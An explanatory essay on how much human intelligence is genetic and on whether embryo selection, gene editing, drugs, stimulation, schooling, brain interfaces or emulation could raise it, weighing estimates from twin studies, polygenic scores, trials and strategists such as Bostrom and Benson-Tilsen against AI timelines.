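Healthy people differ widely in intelligence without taking any drugs. An IQ of 145 is 3 standard deviations above average, so raising an average person's intelligence by that much would not require a kind of brain that has never existed. Raising it to an IQ of 205 might, since probably nobody has one that high. Whether a drug could produce the smaller gain depends partly on what causes the differences between people. Studies of twins, families and whole genomes trace much of the variation to thousands of genetic variants, nearly all with tiny effects. Many of these variants probably act while the brain is developing, which would make their effects hard to reproduce in an adult.

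### How much of the variation is genetic

Heritability is the share of the differences among people in a population that goes with differences in their genes. Twin studies estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies between people:

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins).

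Estimates of the heritability of general intelligence are usually about 50 percent, the figure that would result if identical twins' IQs correlated at 0.75 and fraternal twins' at 0.50. The estimates tend to rise with age, from around 40 percent in childhood to as much as 80 percent late in life.

The formula gives too high a figure if identical twins also have more similar environments in ways that affect IQ. It can also give too low a figure, according to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence cognitive abilities*, a study of twins born in England and Wales in the mid-1990s. People tend to have children with partners of similar intelligence, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically, and the formula counts this extra resemblance as an effect of upbringing.

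Geneticists can also estimate the influence of genes without studying twins, by measuring whether unrelated people who share slightly more DNA have slightly more similar test scores. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, applied this method to whole genomes from UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million British volunteers. Genetic variants accounted for 33 percent of the variation in scores on a short reasoning test. Comparing relatives in the same database gave 41 percent, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had to correct for birthplace because small regional differences in ancestry otherwise inflated the estimate.

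The test has only 13 questions, and people who take it twice get scores that correlate at about 0.61. Much of the variation is therefore noise, which genes can't explain. Dividing 33 percent by 0.61 to correct for this gives 54 percent, close to the twin figure. Sasha Gusev, in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, is more skeptical of the twin estimates. He points out that three newer methods put the average heritability of many traits near 30 percent, and he thinks estimates based on relatives include an unknown amount of influence from shared environment.

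None of these numbers limits what a treatment could do. Heritability describes causes that already vary among people, and a drug nobody has taken is not one of them. If everyone in a valley lacked iodine equally, the deficiency would explain none of the differences in their test scores, yet iodized salt could raise all their children's scores.

### Many small effects and a few large losses

A genome-wide association study tests millions of variants one at a time to see whether people who carry one version score higher on average than people who carry the other. *Genome-wide association meta-analysis in 269,867 individuals identifies new genetic and functional links* (Savage et al., 2018) found 205 regions of the genome associated with intelligence and linked them to 1,016 genes. Including studies of related measures, such as years of schooling, brings the count to nearly 4,000 regions.

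The effects are very small. Suppose that the two versions of a variant are equally common and that it explains one ten-thousandth of the variation in IQ. Each copy of the better version is then worth

√(0.0001 ÷ 0.5) = 0.014 SD,

or 0.2 IQ points. Researchers need around 400,000 people to detect an effect of that size reliably. Knowing that a variant matters also says little about how. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult polygenic g scores* notes that effects this small make it difficult to trace a path from gene to brain to behavior.

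Larger effects do exist, but the established ones are harmful. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, looked in UK Biobank for very rare variants that disable one copy of a gene. They identified eight genes in which such variants lower reasoning scores, slow reactions or shorten schooling. Converted to the IQ scale, the average losses on the reasoning test include:

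- about 8 points for the gene KDM5B, from 79 carriers
- about 12 points for CACNA1A, from 29 carriers
- about 17 points for RC3H2, from 16 carriers, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 24.

*Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* (Fenner, Holmans and colleagues, 2026) also linked rare damaging variants to lower general intelligence in 76,783 people without schizophrenia.

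Chen and colleagues tested whether losing one copy of a gene was associated with reasoning scores. They tested nearly 12,000 genes, and none of the significant results was a gain. The study could have detected large gains as well as losses. A gene with about 30 carriers had roughly an 80 percent chance of reaching significance if losing one copy changed reasoning by a full SD in either direction, though many genes had fewer carriers. The absence of gains is expected if mutation mostly introduces faults that selection is slow to remove.

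One possible exception is CRB1, a gene that causes an inherited eye disease when both copies are faulty. *Enhanced Learning and Memory in Patients with CRB1 Retinopathy* reports that patients had better memory than patients with other diseases of the retina, and higher verbal IQs than the general population. However, people who lose their sight early often develop good memories, and even a careful comparison with other patients may not remove that effect. If the gene is responsible, blocking it might improve memory, but it could also damage eyesight, as the faulty gene does in these patients.

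### From a polygenic score to 50 IQ points

No single genetic variant predicts much, but a polygenic score adds up the effects of thousands. The standard public score explains about 5 percent of the variation in adult intelligence, and better combinations of public data reach about 11 percent. A newer commercial score explains 16 percent of the variation on UK Biobank's reasoning test, but its developer keeps the method partly secret, so outsiders can't verify that figure.

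These percentages come from comparing unrelated people, and some of the prediction does not reflect the variants' effects within a child. Parents with high scores also tend to have more money and education, which benefit their children too. Because siblings share parents, researchers can remove most of this influence by testing whether the sibling with the higher score is also more intelligent. Among the British twins, the score's correlation with adult intelligence was 0.30 between unrelated people and only 0.15 within pairs. The commercial score's correlation fell much less, from 0.41 to 0.36. It is not clear why the results differ so much. The drop is also steep for education, where the latest score accounts for 15 percent of the variation in schooling among unrelated white Americans and about 5 percent among siblings, according to Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis.

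Benson-Tilsen uses a polygenic score to estimate how much genetic selection could achieve. A score that explains 12 percent of the variation has a correlation of √0.12, or about 0.35, with the trait. If effects add up, each SD of increase in the score should then raise the trait by 0.35 SD. He rounds down to one-third and imagines a child whose score is 10 SDs above average:

10 × ⅓ = 3.3 SDs, or 50 IQ points.

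Nobody alive has a score 10 SDs above average. The highest among eight billion people should be a little over 6 SDs above. But a score of 10 SDs is genetically possible. In the simplified example with 1,000 variants, 1 SD is about 22 copies, so a score of 10 SDs requires about 224 more of the better copies than average, and a genome could hold up to 1,000 more than average. Reaching that score would take extensive editing or repeated rounds of selection among cells in a laboratory.

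This calculation assumes that the correlation holds within families, since the child's parents and home stay the same. With the twins' correlation of 0.15, 10 SDs would add 22 points instead of 50. With the commercial score's correlation of 0.36, they would add 53. Noise in the tests lowers both correlations, so the effect on true ability could be larger.

It also assumes that effects keep adding up far beyond anything observed. The twin researchers found no curve in the relationship between score and intelligence, but their sample of a few thousand people contains hardly anyone more than 3 SDs from the mean. Plant and animal breeders have pushed some traits many SDs past their original range, which is encouraging, but breeding for one trait often harms others. Hundreds of improvements to one brain could together hit a limit that no single improvement would reach.

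Editing also assumes that the score identifies the variants that cause the effect. Price, Spencer and Donnelly (2015), in *Progress and promise in understanding the genetic basis of common diseases*, explain that an association usually points to a stretch of DNA with dozens of variants that people inherit together, any of which could be responsible. Selecting whole chromosomes includes the causal variant even if no one knows which it is, whereas editing the wrong variant has no benefit.

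In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev discusses a strange result from a 2022 analysis of UK Biobank by Young and colleagues. Variants' effects on a person's own cognitive ability had a correlation of −0.59 with the effects associated with the same variants in that person's parents. Taken literally, a variant that makes a child smarter would tend to come with a less favorable family background. Gusev doubts this and suspects that biases nobody understands are distorting the polygenic scores. The scores' good results between siblings make it unlikely that they are worthless, but the scores are a poor basis for extrapolating to 10 SDs.

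### What choosing among embryos would give

Companies already offer polygenic tests to parents who use in vitro fertilization. Accuracy between siblings matters most for these tests because, as *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* observes, the companies' whole product is a comparison of genomes from the same family.

Embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people do. Their scores have about half the population's variance, so the spread is √½, or 0.71 of an SD. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean. The expected gain is therefore

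15 × correlation within families × 0.71 × 1.54.

Gusev assumed that the best possible score would explain 14 percent of the variation within families, a correlation of 0.37, and estimated a gain of about 6 points from selecting among ten embryos. The table applies the same method to the other figures.

| Basis of the estimate | Correlation within families | Best of five embryos | Best of ten | 10 SDs on the score |
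|---|---|---|---|---|
| British twins | 0.15 | 2 points | 2 points | 22 points |
| Benson-Tilsen | 0.33 (assumed) | 4 points | 5 points | 50 points |
| Commercial score | 0.36 | 4 points | 6 points | 53 points |
| Gusev's upper limit | 0.37 | 5 points | 6 points | 56 points |

The last two columns differ so much because choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by only about 1.1 SDs. Choosing from twenty would increase that gain by about a fifth, and choosing from a thousand would roughly double it. Even ten healthy embryos is optimistic, and some would not lead to a birth. Critics who call embryo selection weak and enthusiasts who expect 50 points from genetics can therefore agree on the correlation and disagree about whether anyone will be able to raise the score nine times as much.

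### Whether a weak variant means a weak drug

Any one common genetic variant explains far less than 1 percent of the differences in IQ. Some people infer from this that a drug acting on any one gene must be nearly useless.

Price and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a misconception. Natural selection tends to keep variants with large harmful effects from becoming common, so a common variant usually alters its gene only slightly. A drug can alter the same gene's product much more. Statins, the standard example, block HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme the body uses to make cholesterol. *Small genetic effects do not preclude drug development* gives the effect of a common variant in that enzyme's gene as 0.1 SD of cholesterol. For LDL cholesterol, the harmful kind, *The cholesterol debate through the lens of human genetics* puts 0.1 SD at about 4 milligrams per deciliter. A statin that lowers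 LDL by 40 percent takes someone from 140 to 84. That fall of 56 milligrams, or 1.4 SDs, is about fourteen times the variant's effect.

Drug companies' records support the reply. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, compared thousands of drug programs and found that those with genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely to get from first human trials to the market. The size of the genetic effect made no significant difference. Yet few associations lead to a drug. Genome-wide studies had implicated 217 genes in type 2 diabetes by 2020. Excluding genes that also had stronger evidence from a rare inherited disease, only one was the target of a marketed drug. A drug can reach the market with only a modest benefit, so these figures don't show whether gains of several SDs are possible.

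Small effects from gene variants therefore do not always mean that drugs will have small effects. But cholesterol is an unusually favorable case. Its production depends heavily on a single enzyme, and for most people lower cholesterol is better over a wide range. Nobody has found a single target with similar influence over intelligence, and both too little and too much dopamine seem to do harm.

Rare variants are a better guide than common ones, because a drug that blocks a protein resembles a variant that disables its gene. People born with a disabled copy of PCSK9 have low LDL and seem healthy, which encouraged companies to develop drugs that block its protein. Chen and colleagues in effect looked for a gene that raises intelligence when disabled, but the disabled genes they found were all linked to lower intelligence. Their search could not show what would happen if a drug removed nearly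 all of a protein, increased one, or acted only in adulthood.

For a few targets, drug trials provide evidence that doesn't rely on genetics. At ordinary doses, methylphenidate blocks a large share of the brain's dopamine transporters, which is a much bigger change than a common genetic variant makes. The average gain in trials is about 0.2 SD. Most of the 1,016 genes linked to intelligence have not been tested this way in healthy adults.

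A narrower version of the skeptics' argument still holds. Because high intelligence comes from many genetic variants, a drug can't produce it by imitating one of them. It would have to push some target much further than natural variation does, and doing so would have to help. The genetic evidence suggests that the search for such a drug would be long and have poor odds, but it doesn't show that the search must fail.

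### Whether adulthood is too late

Intelligence variants may have had much of their effect by age 60, whereas a statin still works at that age because the liver keeps making cholesterol. Benson-Tilsen makes this argument about editing genes in adult brains, writing that learning windows have passed, many genes are no longer active, damage has accumulated, and many cells would not receive the edits. His optimistic upper limit for the method is 2 or 3 SDs, but he cites no data for it. A drug would avoid the problem of reaching every cell but would face the others.

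The best genetic support is that genes for adult ability overlap with genes for developmental disorders. In two Finnish samples, people with a disabled copy of one of Chen and colleagues' eight genes had about five times the usual odds of a developmental disorder or intellectual disability. These genes clearly matter to a growing brain, but they may also matter to an adult one, since a gene can help build a connection between neurons and later help run it. Price and colleagues say the biology relevant to psychiatric conditions could lie in brain development, in the adult brain or in both.

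The twin data provide some evidence that the effects continue past early childhood. The correlation between the polygenic score and intelligence among unrelated people rose from 0.20 in childhood to 0.25 in adolescence and 0.30 in adulthood. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence cognitive abilities* gives the usual explanation, that people increasingly choose surroundings that suit their genetic leanings. A child who finds reading easy reads more, and the reading adds to the child's advantage. If this explanation is right, part of the genetic advantage comes from years of activity, and an adult who gained the same aptitude from a drug might need years to benefit fully.

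Some developmental changes are reversible. Soon after birth, the body switches from fetal hemoglobin to the adult kind, which is defective in people with sickle cell disease. Genome-wide studies identified a gene, BCL11A, that helps keep the fetal kind switched off, and disabling it corrected the disease in mice. Benson-Tilsen considers whether a few signaling molecules could similarly restore a child's capacity to learn in an adult brain, though he says he hasn't looked into it enough to know whether the idea makes sense. Blood is an easier case because the marrow makes new blood cells throughout life. An adult can't replace the brain's wiring in the same way, and long-range connections pruned in childhood may never regrow.

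### Iodine, lead and schooling

Correcting iodine deficiency is the most impressive example of a simple environmental change that raises intelligence. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormone, which guides the growth of a fetus's brain. Qian and colleagues (2005) pooled Chinese studies and found that children in severely deficient areas scored about 12.5 IQ points lower than other children. Supplements before and during pregnancy recovered nearly 9 of those points. Programs that reach people with milder deficiencies probably add 3 or 4. Iodine given after birth can't undo most of the damage from a severe shortage during pregnancy.

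Lanphear and colleagues (2005) combined data on 1,333 children and linked a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per deciliter to a loss of nearly 4 IQ points, and a further rise to 20 to a loss of about 2 more. The studies were observational, and lead is more common in poor neighborhoods, so some of the difference may reflect poverty. Removing lead, like supplying iodine, only repairs a deficit, so neither helps a healthy gifted child.

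Even the 12.5 points for severe iodine deficiency fall within Benson-Tilsen's weak band. This is a useful comparison when someone claims a larger gain from a pill, because iodine corrects a severe shortage at the most sensitive stage of life, and a pill for healthy adults has neither advantage.

Schooling is the exception among these interventions, because it does more than repair a deficit and people can have more of it. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) analyzed 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people. They used three kinds of study, each meant to separate the effect of school from the tendency of able children to stay in it longer:

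- Studies that controlled for earlier intelligence gave about 1 IQ point per additional year of education.
- Studies of laws that made children stay in school longer gave about 2 points.
- Studies that compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school gave about 5 points.

Each additional year of education raised IQ by an average of 3.4 points, many times modafinil's estimated effect. But it is unclear whether the gains keep accumulating over many years, and the earlier study by Ritchie and colleagues found them in particular skills instead of general intelligence. The people whose intelligence the strategists most want to raise have usually spent twenty years in education already.

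## How strategists compare drugs and stimulation with genetics, interfaces and emulation

Nobody has yet made a person smarter by editing a genome or simulating a brain, so no trial can compare those methods with modafinil. The comparison rests on the judgment of a few people who have thought about all the methods together, mainly Nick Bostrom and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Both expect far more from genetics than from drugs or stimulation. Bostrom, a philosopher, argues from evolution and the complexity of the brain. Benson-Tilsen founded an organization that promotes genetic methods and says he knows much less about the alternatives.

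### A pill for everyone

In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom and Roache (2009) judged that biomedical methods gave modest gains at best, typically 10 to 20 percent on some laboratory test. They were still hopeful because a cheap, safe pill might improve thinking as much as years of extra schooling, in a tiny fraction of the time. They also expected a drug's effects to be broad. Memory tricks can improve performance on one memorization task by 1,000 percent but help with little else, while a drug that slightly improved working memory would help with every task that depends on it. Later trials give this expectation little support, since methylphenidate improved recall without measurably improving updating or task switching.

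Bostrom and Roache blamed the lack of better drugs partly on regulation. Regulators approve drugs that treat diseases, so a company has little reason to develop one that only helps healthy people. Academics struggle to fund enhancement research unless they link it to an illness. The record of existing drugs is therefore a poor guide to what a serious search for enhancers would find. It is still some evidence that enhancers are hard to find, because companies have spent heavily on drugs to improve patients' thinking, and two of these, iclepertin and zatolmilast, failed.

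Bostrom told Oxford Alumni Magazine (2009) that he was fairly skeptical of the smart drugs then available. He thought coffee, Ritalin and modafinil gave some people short-term benefits, mainly more energy and easier concentration. He expected the memory drugs then in development to improve one part of cognition at the expense of another. But he thought an effective drug that was safe for long-term use would be very valuable.

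A proposal on LessWrong the same year recommended mass enhancement as a way to reduce existential risks, which Bostrom's *Existential Risks* defines as threats that could cause human extinction or destroy the potential of intelligent life from Earth. The proposer argued that more intelligent people believe fewer falsehoods and choose better governments. The only condition was that large numbers of people could feasibly use the method, so pills, better nutrition and TMS would all have counted.

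The evidence for this was mostly correlational. Anders Sandberg suggested a study that linked intelligence to the quality of government, but a commenter pointed out that such research had estimated intelligence from schoolchildren's test results, and good government may itself produce good schools. Another commenter thought that disasters with AI or biotechnology were most likely to come from moderately intelligent people who meant well, in which case having more of them would add to the danger. A third objected that no known pill raised the average person's IQ by 10 points. The proposer replied that nobody had looked very hard, which was a fair answer in 2009 but is weaker now that researchers have run dozens more trials.

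### "Weaksauce"

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about minds that could far surpass our own, describes the effects of existing smart drugs as "variable, marginal, and generally dubious". Bostrom allows that future drugs might work better and have fewer side effects, but he finds it "implausible, on both neurological and evolutionary grounds" that adding some chemical to a healthy person's brain could cause a dramatic rise in intelligence.

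The evolutionary argument is the same as the optimality challenge. The neurological argument is that a brain depends on a delicate balance of many factors, especially while it forms in the embryo, so an improvement would have to tune that balance rather than simply flood the brain with a substance. This is sensible, though Bostrom cites no experiment that tests it. The Doogie mice show that one molecular change can make a complex brain learn faster, so complexity alone doesn't prove the argument. Bostrom's claim also covers only a dramatic rise from a single chemical and doesn't rule out small gains or combinations.

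*SRG 4*, a set of notes for an online group that read the book in October 2014, sums up Bostrom's view of nootropics as "probably not very" promising and recommends checking it more thoroughly. According to the notes, several nootropics once looked promising, but researchers then seem to have lost interest, which publication bias could explain. The notes also say that Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher who has written a great deal about nootropics, would not have been surprised if creatine gave ordinary people 3 extra IQ points. A later trial by Sandkühler and colleagues pointed to a smaller gain, if any, and even 3 points would be well inside the weak band.

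Benson-Tilsen's 2024 overview is blunter, dismissing nootropics as "weaksauce", slang for feeble, without giving data. He calls TMS "probably weaksauce", and ultrasound too. His standard is extreme, since he also applies the word to a good night's sleep. He thinks neurofeedback, in which people watch a live display of their brain activity and try to change it, is a slightly better bet. He labels the numbers in the table comparing his main candidates as made up.

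Tsvi Benson-Tilsen does not dismiss every drug. His list of candidates for strong intelligence amplification includes signaling molecules, taken as drugs, that might restore a child's ability to learn. A commenter on his overview objected that researchers have not fully explored ultrasound either, and that there is no reason to think it inherently weaker than signaling molecules. The objection is fair, since Benson-Tilsen has no measured gain in intelligence from either method.

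### The case against weak methods

In 2026 Benson-Tilsen explained why he would not prioritize research on weak methods. He argues that the hard part is learning which interventions raise general intelligence at all, and that anyone who had learned this could probably push the same method further. He therefore doubts that small gains are an easier place to start. His example is embryo selection, which adds only a few points today but relies on a polygenic score that someone would also need to add fifty.

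He also thinks that intelligence brings increasing returns, so that going from an IQ of 130 to 160 lets someone do much more additional good than going from 100 to 130. He marks this claim as needing a citation. *SRG 4* mentions research that found ability predicted later success at work even among students in the top 1 percent for quantitative ability. This is evidence that extra ability remains useful near the top, but it doesn't show that each point is worth more than the last.

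Benson-Tilsen's complaint that weak methods don't improve general intelligence applies well to drugs and stimulation. Most of them are meant to improve alertness, focus or mood, or to reduce the need for sleep. They may help a person get more done without helping them grasp a more complex idea or learn three times as fast, a difference he says already exists between people. The trials are consistent with this.

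The gains from weak methods may also fail to add up. Two stimulants that both raise dopamine have overlapping effects, and past a certain point raising it further does harm. Treatments that work in different ways are more likely to combine well. Benson-Tilsen imagines combining an implant that gives the brain something new to learn from with a drug that speeds up the learning, but someone would have to develop both. He expects genetic improvements to add up better because genes control many separate mechanisms.

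Small gains are hard to measure, as George3d6's experiment illustrated. They may take weeks to appear, people improve at the tests with practice, and enthusiasts can fool themselves or cheat. This problem may be more tractable than Benson-Tilsen suggests. If researchers gave each of about 3,200 volunteers an independent 50 percent chance of receiving each of ten treatments, they would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 SD from any particular treatment. Because every volunteer helps to test all ten, the trial would need hardly more people than a trial of a single treatment. If all ten worked and their effects added up, the combined gain would be 1 SD, the bottom of the medium band. However, it would be difficult to find ten treatments that have any effect at all and are safe together.

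Benson-Tilsen doubts that weak methods would lead to strong ones. There may be no powerful enhancers among drugs that adjust neurotransmitters, and current that affects large areas of the brain reveals little about what a precise device should do. The history of the Doogie mice counts somewhat against him. Experiments with drugs that blocked NMDA receptors helped to identify the receptor that Tang and colleagues later altered, so a crude drug can point to a good target even if it is useless as an enhancer.

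A weak method also wouldn't necessarily spread quickly. Benson-Tilsen counts adequate sleep as a real but weak method, yet a quarter or more of American adults sleep poorly. He thinks 40 minutes of electrical stimulation a day would be about as inconvenient as going to bed on time. A pill would be easier, but users would have little reason to keep buying it if the benefit were too small to notice.

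He remained dissatisfied with the essay after heavy editing, says he did not research it thoroughly, and thinks any of its arguments could easily be wrong. He also admits that his idea of a weak method is muddled. Part of his definition covers plans that have no good reason to expect a gain in general intelligence, so those plans look unpromising by definition. He says that one new, affordable treatment with a proven gain would almost completely answer the essay. He suspects that some weak methods are within reach, and suggests a determined, well-organized and publicly documented search as the next step.

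### What small gains do at the top

A bell curve falls so steeply at its upper end that even a small shift greatly increases the number of people above a high cutoff. In Benson-Tilsen's example, raising the IQ of a tenth of the population by half a standard deviation made IQs of 160 and above about 1.6 times as common, while raising the IQ of one person in a hundred by 3 standard deviations made them about fifty times as common. He estimates very roughly that a weak method needs 100 times as many users as a strong one to have the same effect on the upper tail, but in this example it would need nearly 800 times as many.

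The same reasoning gives an optimistic estimate for modafinil. If everyone on Earth took it and it raised general intelligence by 0.12 SD, its average effect on laboratory tasks, people would need a natural IQ of 158.2 to reach 160. About one person in 19,100 has a natural IQ that high, while one in 31,600 reaches 160 without the drug. The number of people at 160 or above would therefore rise by a factor of about 1.65, slightly more than if a tenth of the population gained half an SD. The table applies these changes to a population of eight billion and adds Benson-Tilsen's goal of 7 SDs.

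| Change | People with an IQ of 160 or more | Expected number with 205 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250,000 | 0.01 |
| Everyone gains 0.12 SD | 420,000 | 0.02 |
| 10 percent gain 0.5 SD | 410,000 | 0.04 |
| 1 percent gain 3 SDs | 13 million | 2,500 |

The extra 170,000 very able people in the second row would greatly benefit science and medicine, and a cheap pill that produced them would deserve enormous funding. It would not help someone who believes that solving the alignment problem requires minds 7 SDs above the mean, because the world would still almost certainly contain none. A drug could therefore achieve the mass enhancement that people discussed in 2009 and still be useless for the strong amplification that Benson-Tilsen wants.

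The trials do not justify even the table's second row. Roberts and colleagues averaged results from separate laboratory tasks done a few hours after one dose, whereas the table assumes a lasting gain in general intelligence. The uncertainty in their average alone means the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.4.

The calculation also assumes that the most able people gain as much as everyone else, which an average gain doesn't show. If people below the mean gained 0.24 SD and people above it gained nothing, the average gain would still be 0.12 SD, but no additional people would reach 160. Baseline dependence, if it is real, would push the result in this direction. If the strong form seen in the knapsack trial held for general intelligence, giving everyone stimulants could reduce the number of people at the top.

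### Where larger gains would come from

Genetic methods use differences that already exist between people, so researchers do not need to know how an intelligent brain works. They can use a polygenic score to identify variants that tend to accompany high intelligence, and combining enough of these in one embryo might add the 50 points that Benson-Tilsen calculates. Bostrom proposes iterated embryo selection, in which a laboratory turns stem cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, makes new embryos from them and repeats the process. He estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos for ten generations would add somewhat less than 130 IQ points if researchers knew the effects of all the relevant common variants. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main obstacle is the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry a particular set of these marks, which a healthy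 child needs, and when he wrote in 2024 nobody fully understood how to reproduce it in laboratory-made cells.

Brain-to-brain interfaces would add connections, either within one brain or between two people's brains. About half the volume of a human brain is white matter, the long insulated fibers that carry signals between regions, compared with about a tenth in rodents. Benson-Tilsen infers that fast long-distance communication is important to intelligence and proposes adding more of it by linking distant regions of a brain with electrodes. The main obstacle is the number of connections needed. He put existing implants at fewer than 10,000 and guessed that a major effect would take more than a million. Electrodes also killed more neurons than they recorded, so nobody could safely scale them up a hundredfold. Linking two people's brains might need far fewer connections, but he is unsure that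 it would make either person much better at hard problems.

Benson-Tilsen has more basic doubts about ordinary brain-computer interfaces, because nobody knows how to write a program whose output would help neurons think. Bostrom was skeptical for a related reason. The human eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, so an implant that delivered more information would not remove the bottleneck, which is making sense of it. A healthy person can also use a computer through a screen without risking infection or bleeding. *SRG 4* includes these doubts in its summaries of Bostrom's book. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's overview, who had researched the subject for several years, thought interfaces had much more potential than Benson-Tilsen allowed.

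Whole brain emulation would involve scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. Researchers could then speed up the model, copy it and test changes on the copies. A model that ran a thousand times faster than the original brain would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. According to Benson-Tilsen, the main scientific obstacle is that little is known about processes in neurons that take longer than about five seconds, which he thinks are necessary for the kind of thinking that matters. In 2014 Bostrom noted that biologists had mapped the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in the 1980s but still lacked information needed to emulate them, such as the strength of the connections.

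Benson-Tilsen considers emulation both harder and riskier than the other routes. Partial success could help people build AGI, which he wants to prevent. Engineers might also fill gaps in the model with whatever worked and produce a mind whose values were no longer human. Some readers thought he was too pessimistic about the timing, and one cited the prediction site Manifold, where traders put the chance of emulation by 2039 at 48 percent. Another replied that such sites give weak evidence about distant events because traders prefer to bet on questions that resolve soon.

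No one has shown that interfaces or emulation can raise a healthy person's intelligence by even one point, so in that respect they have less evidence behind them than modafinil does. Strategists still list them because their supporters can describe how a very large gain might happen, and nobody has given a comparable account for a stimulant. Genetics has a measured effect, since siblings with higher polygenic scores tend to be more intelligent, and there is a way to make that effect larger. This makes Benson-Tilsen's preference for genetics easier to defend than his ranking of the other methods.

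### Whether help could arrive in time

An embryo that parents select today will not become an adult until the mid-2040s, and might not finish a doctorate until the 2050s. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers much sooner, probably in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). If that is right, genetic enhancement of children would come about twenty years too late. The commenter who favored interfaces likewise wrote that there was not nearly enough time for even one generation.

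This is a good reason to reconsider drugs and stimulation, even if they are no better than genetics. A method that works on adults could help people who are already trained and working on the problem. Benson-Tilsen concedes that early gains from such a method would reach researchers much faster than those from embryo selection.

Supporters of genetics can answer that they never expected to outpace AI at its present speed. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, want AI development halted first. Benson-Tilsen thought in 2024 that there were probably some decades left before AGI, and added that delaying it only helps if people eventually have a way out of the problem. The genetic strategy therefore depends on AI progress being halted or slowed for decades, or stalling by itself.

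A genetic program could also be worth pursuing because forecasts are uncertain. Before the AI Futures Project's November update, its forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only even odds that such AI would arrive before 2029. The update moved the group's dates closer, but it shows that they can change a lot in a short time. If there is a 10 percent chance that AGI will take more than 25 years, a genetic program has at most a 10 percent chance of producing adults in time. That may still justify the cost if thousands of extraordinary people would make the difference between survival and extinction.

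Adult methods have a timing problem too. No new drug will go from discovery to safe use by the end of 2027. Bostrom allows at least ten years between a proof of concept and use in patients, so a compound discovered in 2029 might be ready around 2039. It would have an advantage over genetics only if AGI arrived after the drug was ready and before the selected children had grown up. Willing volunteers could take an unapproved drug earlier, at their own risk. A commenter on the overview added that an adult who became 2 SDs smarter might still need about ten years to master a new field, although this applies less to someone who already works on alignment.

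Existing drugs are ready in time, but they do too little. Benson-Tilsen's companion essay on the possible harms of amplification, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, describes a strong gain as 30 or 50 IQ points, enough to turn an average person into a genius. A stimulant may help more by adding hours of alertness than by raising intelligence, particularly in a crisis that lasts months.

Another reader suggested that repeated medium amplification could make a single very powerful method unnecessary. If researchers could raise the average IQ by 2 SDs (30 points), the population would include many people able to find the next improvement, which could lead to further gains. This is a sound reason to value medium amplification. But each round would take years of training and research, and no drug or device has come close to providing the first 30 points.

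### The case for research on adults

Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the short timelines and want more research on adult biology. An overview of biotechnological methods for adults, posted on LessWrong in August 2025, says there may not be time to wait for children to grow up, and covers treatments other than gene editing. It focuses mostly on how brain cells grow, connect and get energy, rather than on the neurotransmitters that current stimulants adjust.

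Its most interesting proposal is to act on master regulators, proteins that each control hundreds of other genes, so that one drug could change the activity of many genes at once. It is less clear whether this would raise intelligence, because a high polygenic score consists of many separate improvements, some of which probably make a gene more active and others less. A regulator that turned up all its genes would not reproduce that pattern and might undo some of it.

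The overview suggests searching for suitable drugs by comparing the molecules in the brains of high and low performers. Researchers would look through existing records of what drugs do to cells, pick compounds that shift the low performers' molecular pattern toward the high performers', and test whether they help people learn. The overview predicts that AI will make this much faster. But a pattern found in able adults may be a result of their ability, or a trace of how their brains developed decades earlier, and in either case copying it with a drug could achieve nothing.

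Dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals, illustrate how large a change might be needed. The overview reports that differences in dendrites accounted for about 25 percent of the variation in IQ among the people whose brain tissue researchers examined. That is a correlation of 0.5 (√0.25), which is very high for a single feature of the brain. Even if the whole correlation were causal, growing a person's dendrites by 1 SD would raise intelligence by only 0.5 SD, or 7.5 IQ points. Strong amplification, which starts at a gain of 2.5 SDs in intelligence, would take 5 SDs of dendrite growth.

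The overview warns that indiscriminate growth could cause seizures or tumors, and favors making neurons more responsive to learning so that they grow only where a person uses them. Such a treatment could take months or years of study to show its full effect. The overview also acknowledges that nobody has a robust estimate of how much any of these methods, apart from gene editing, would raise IQ.
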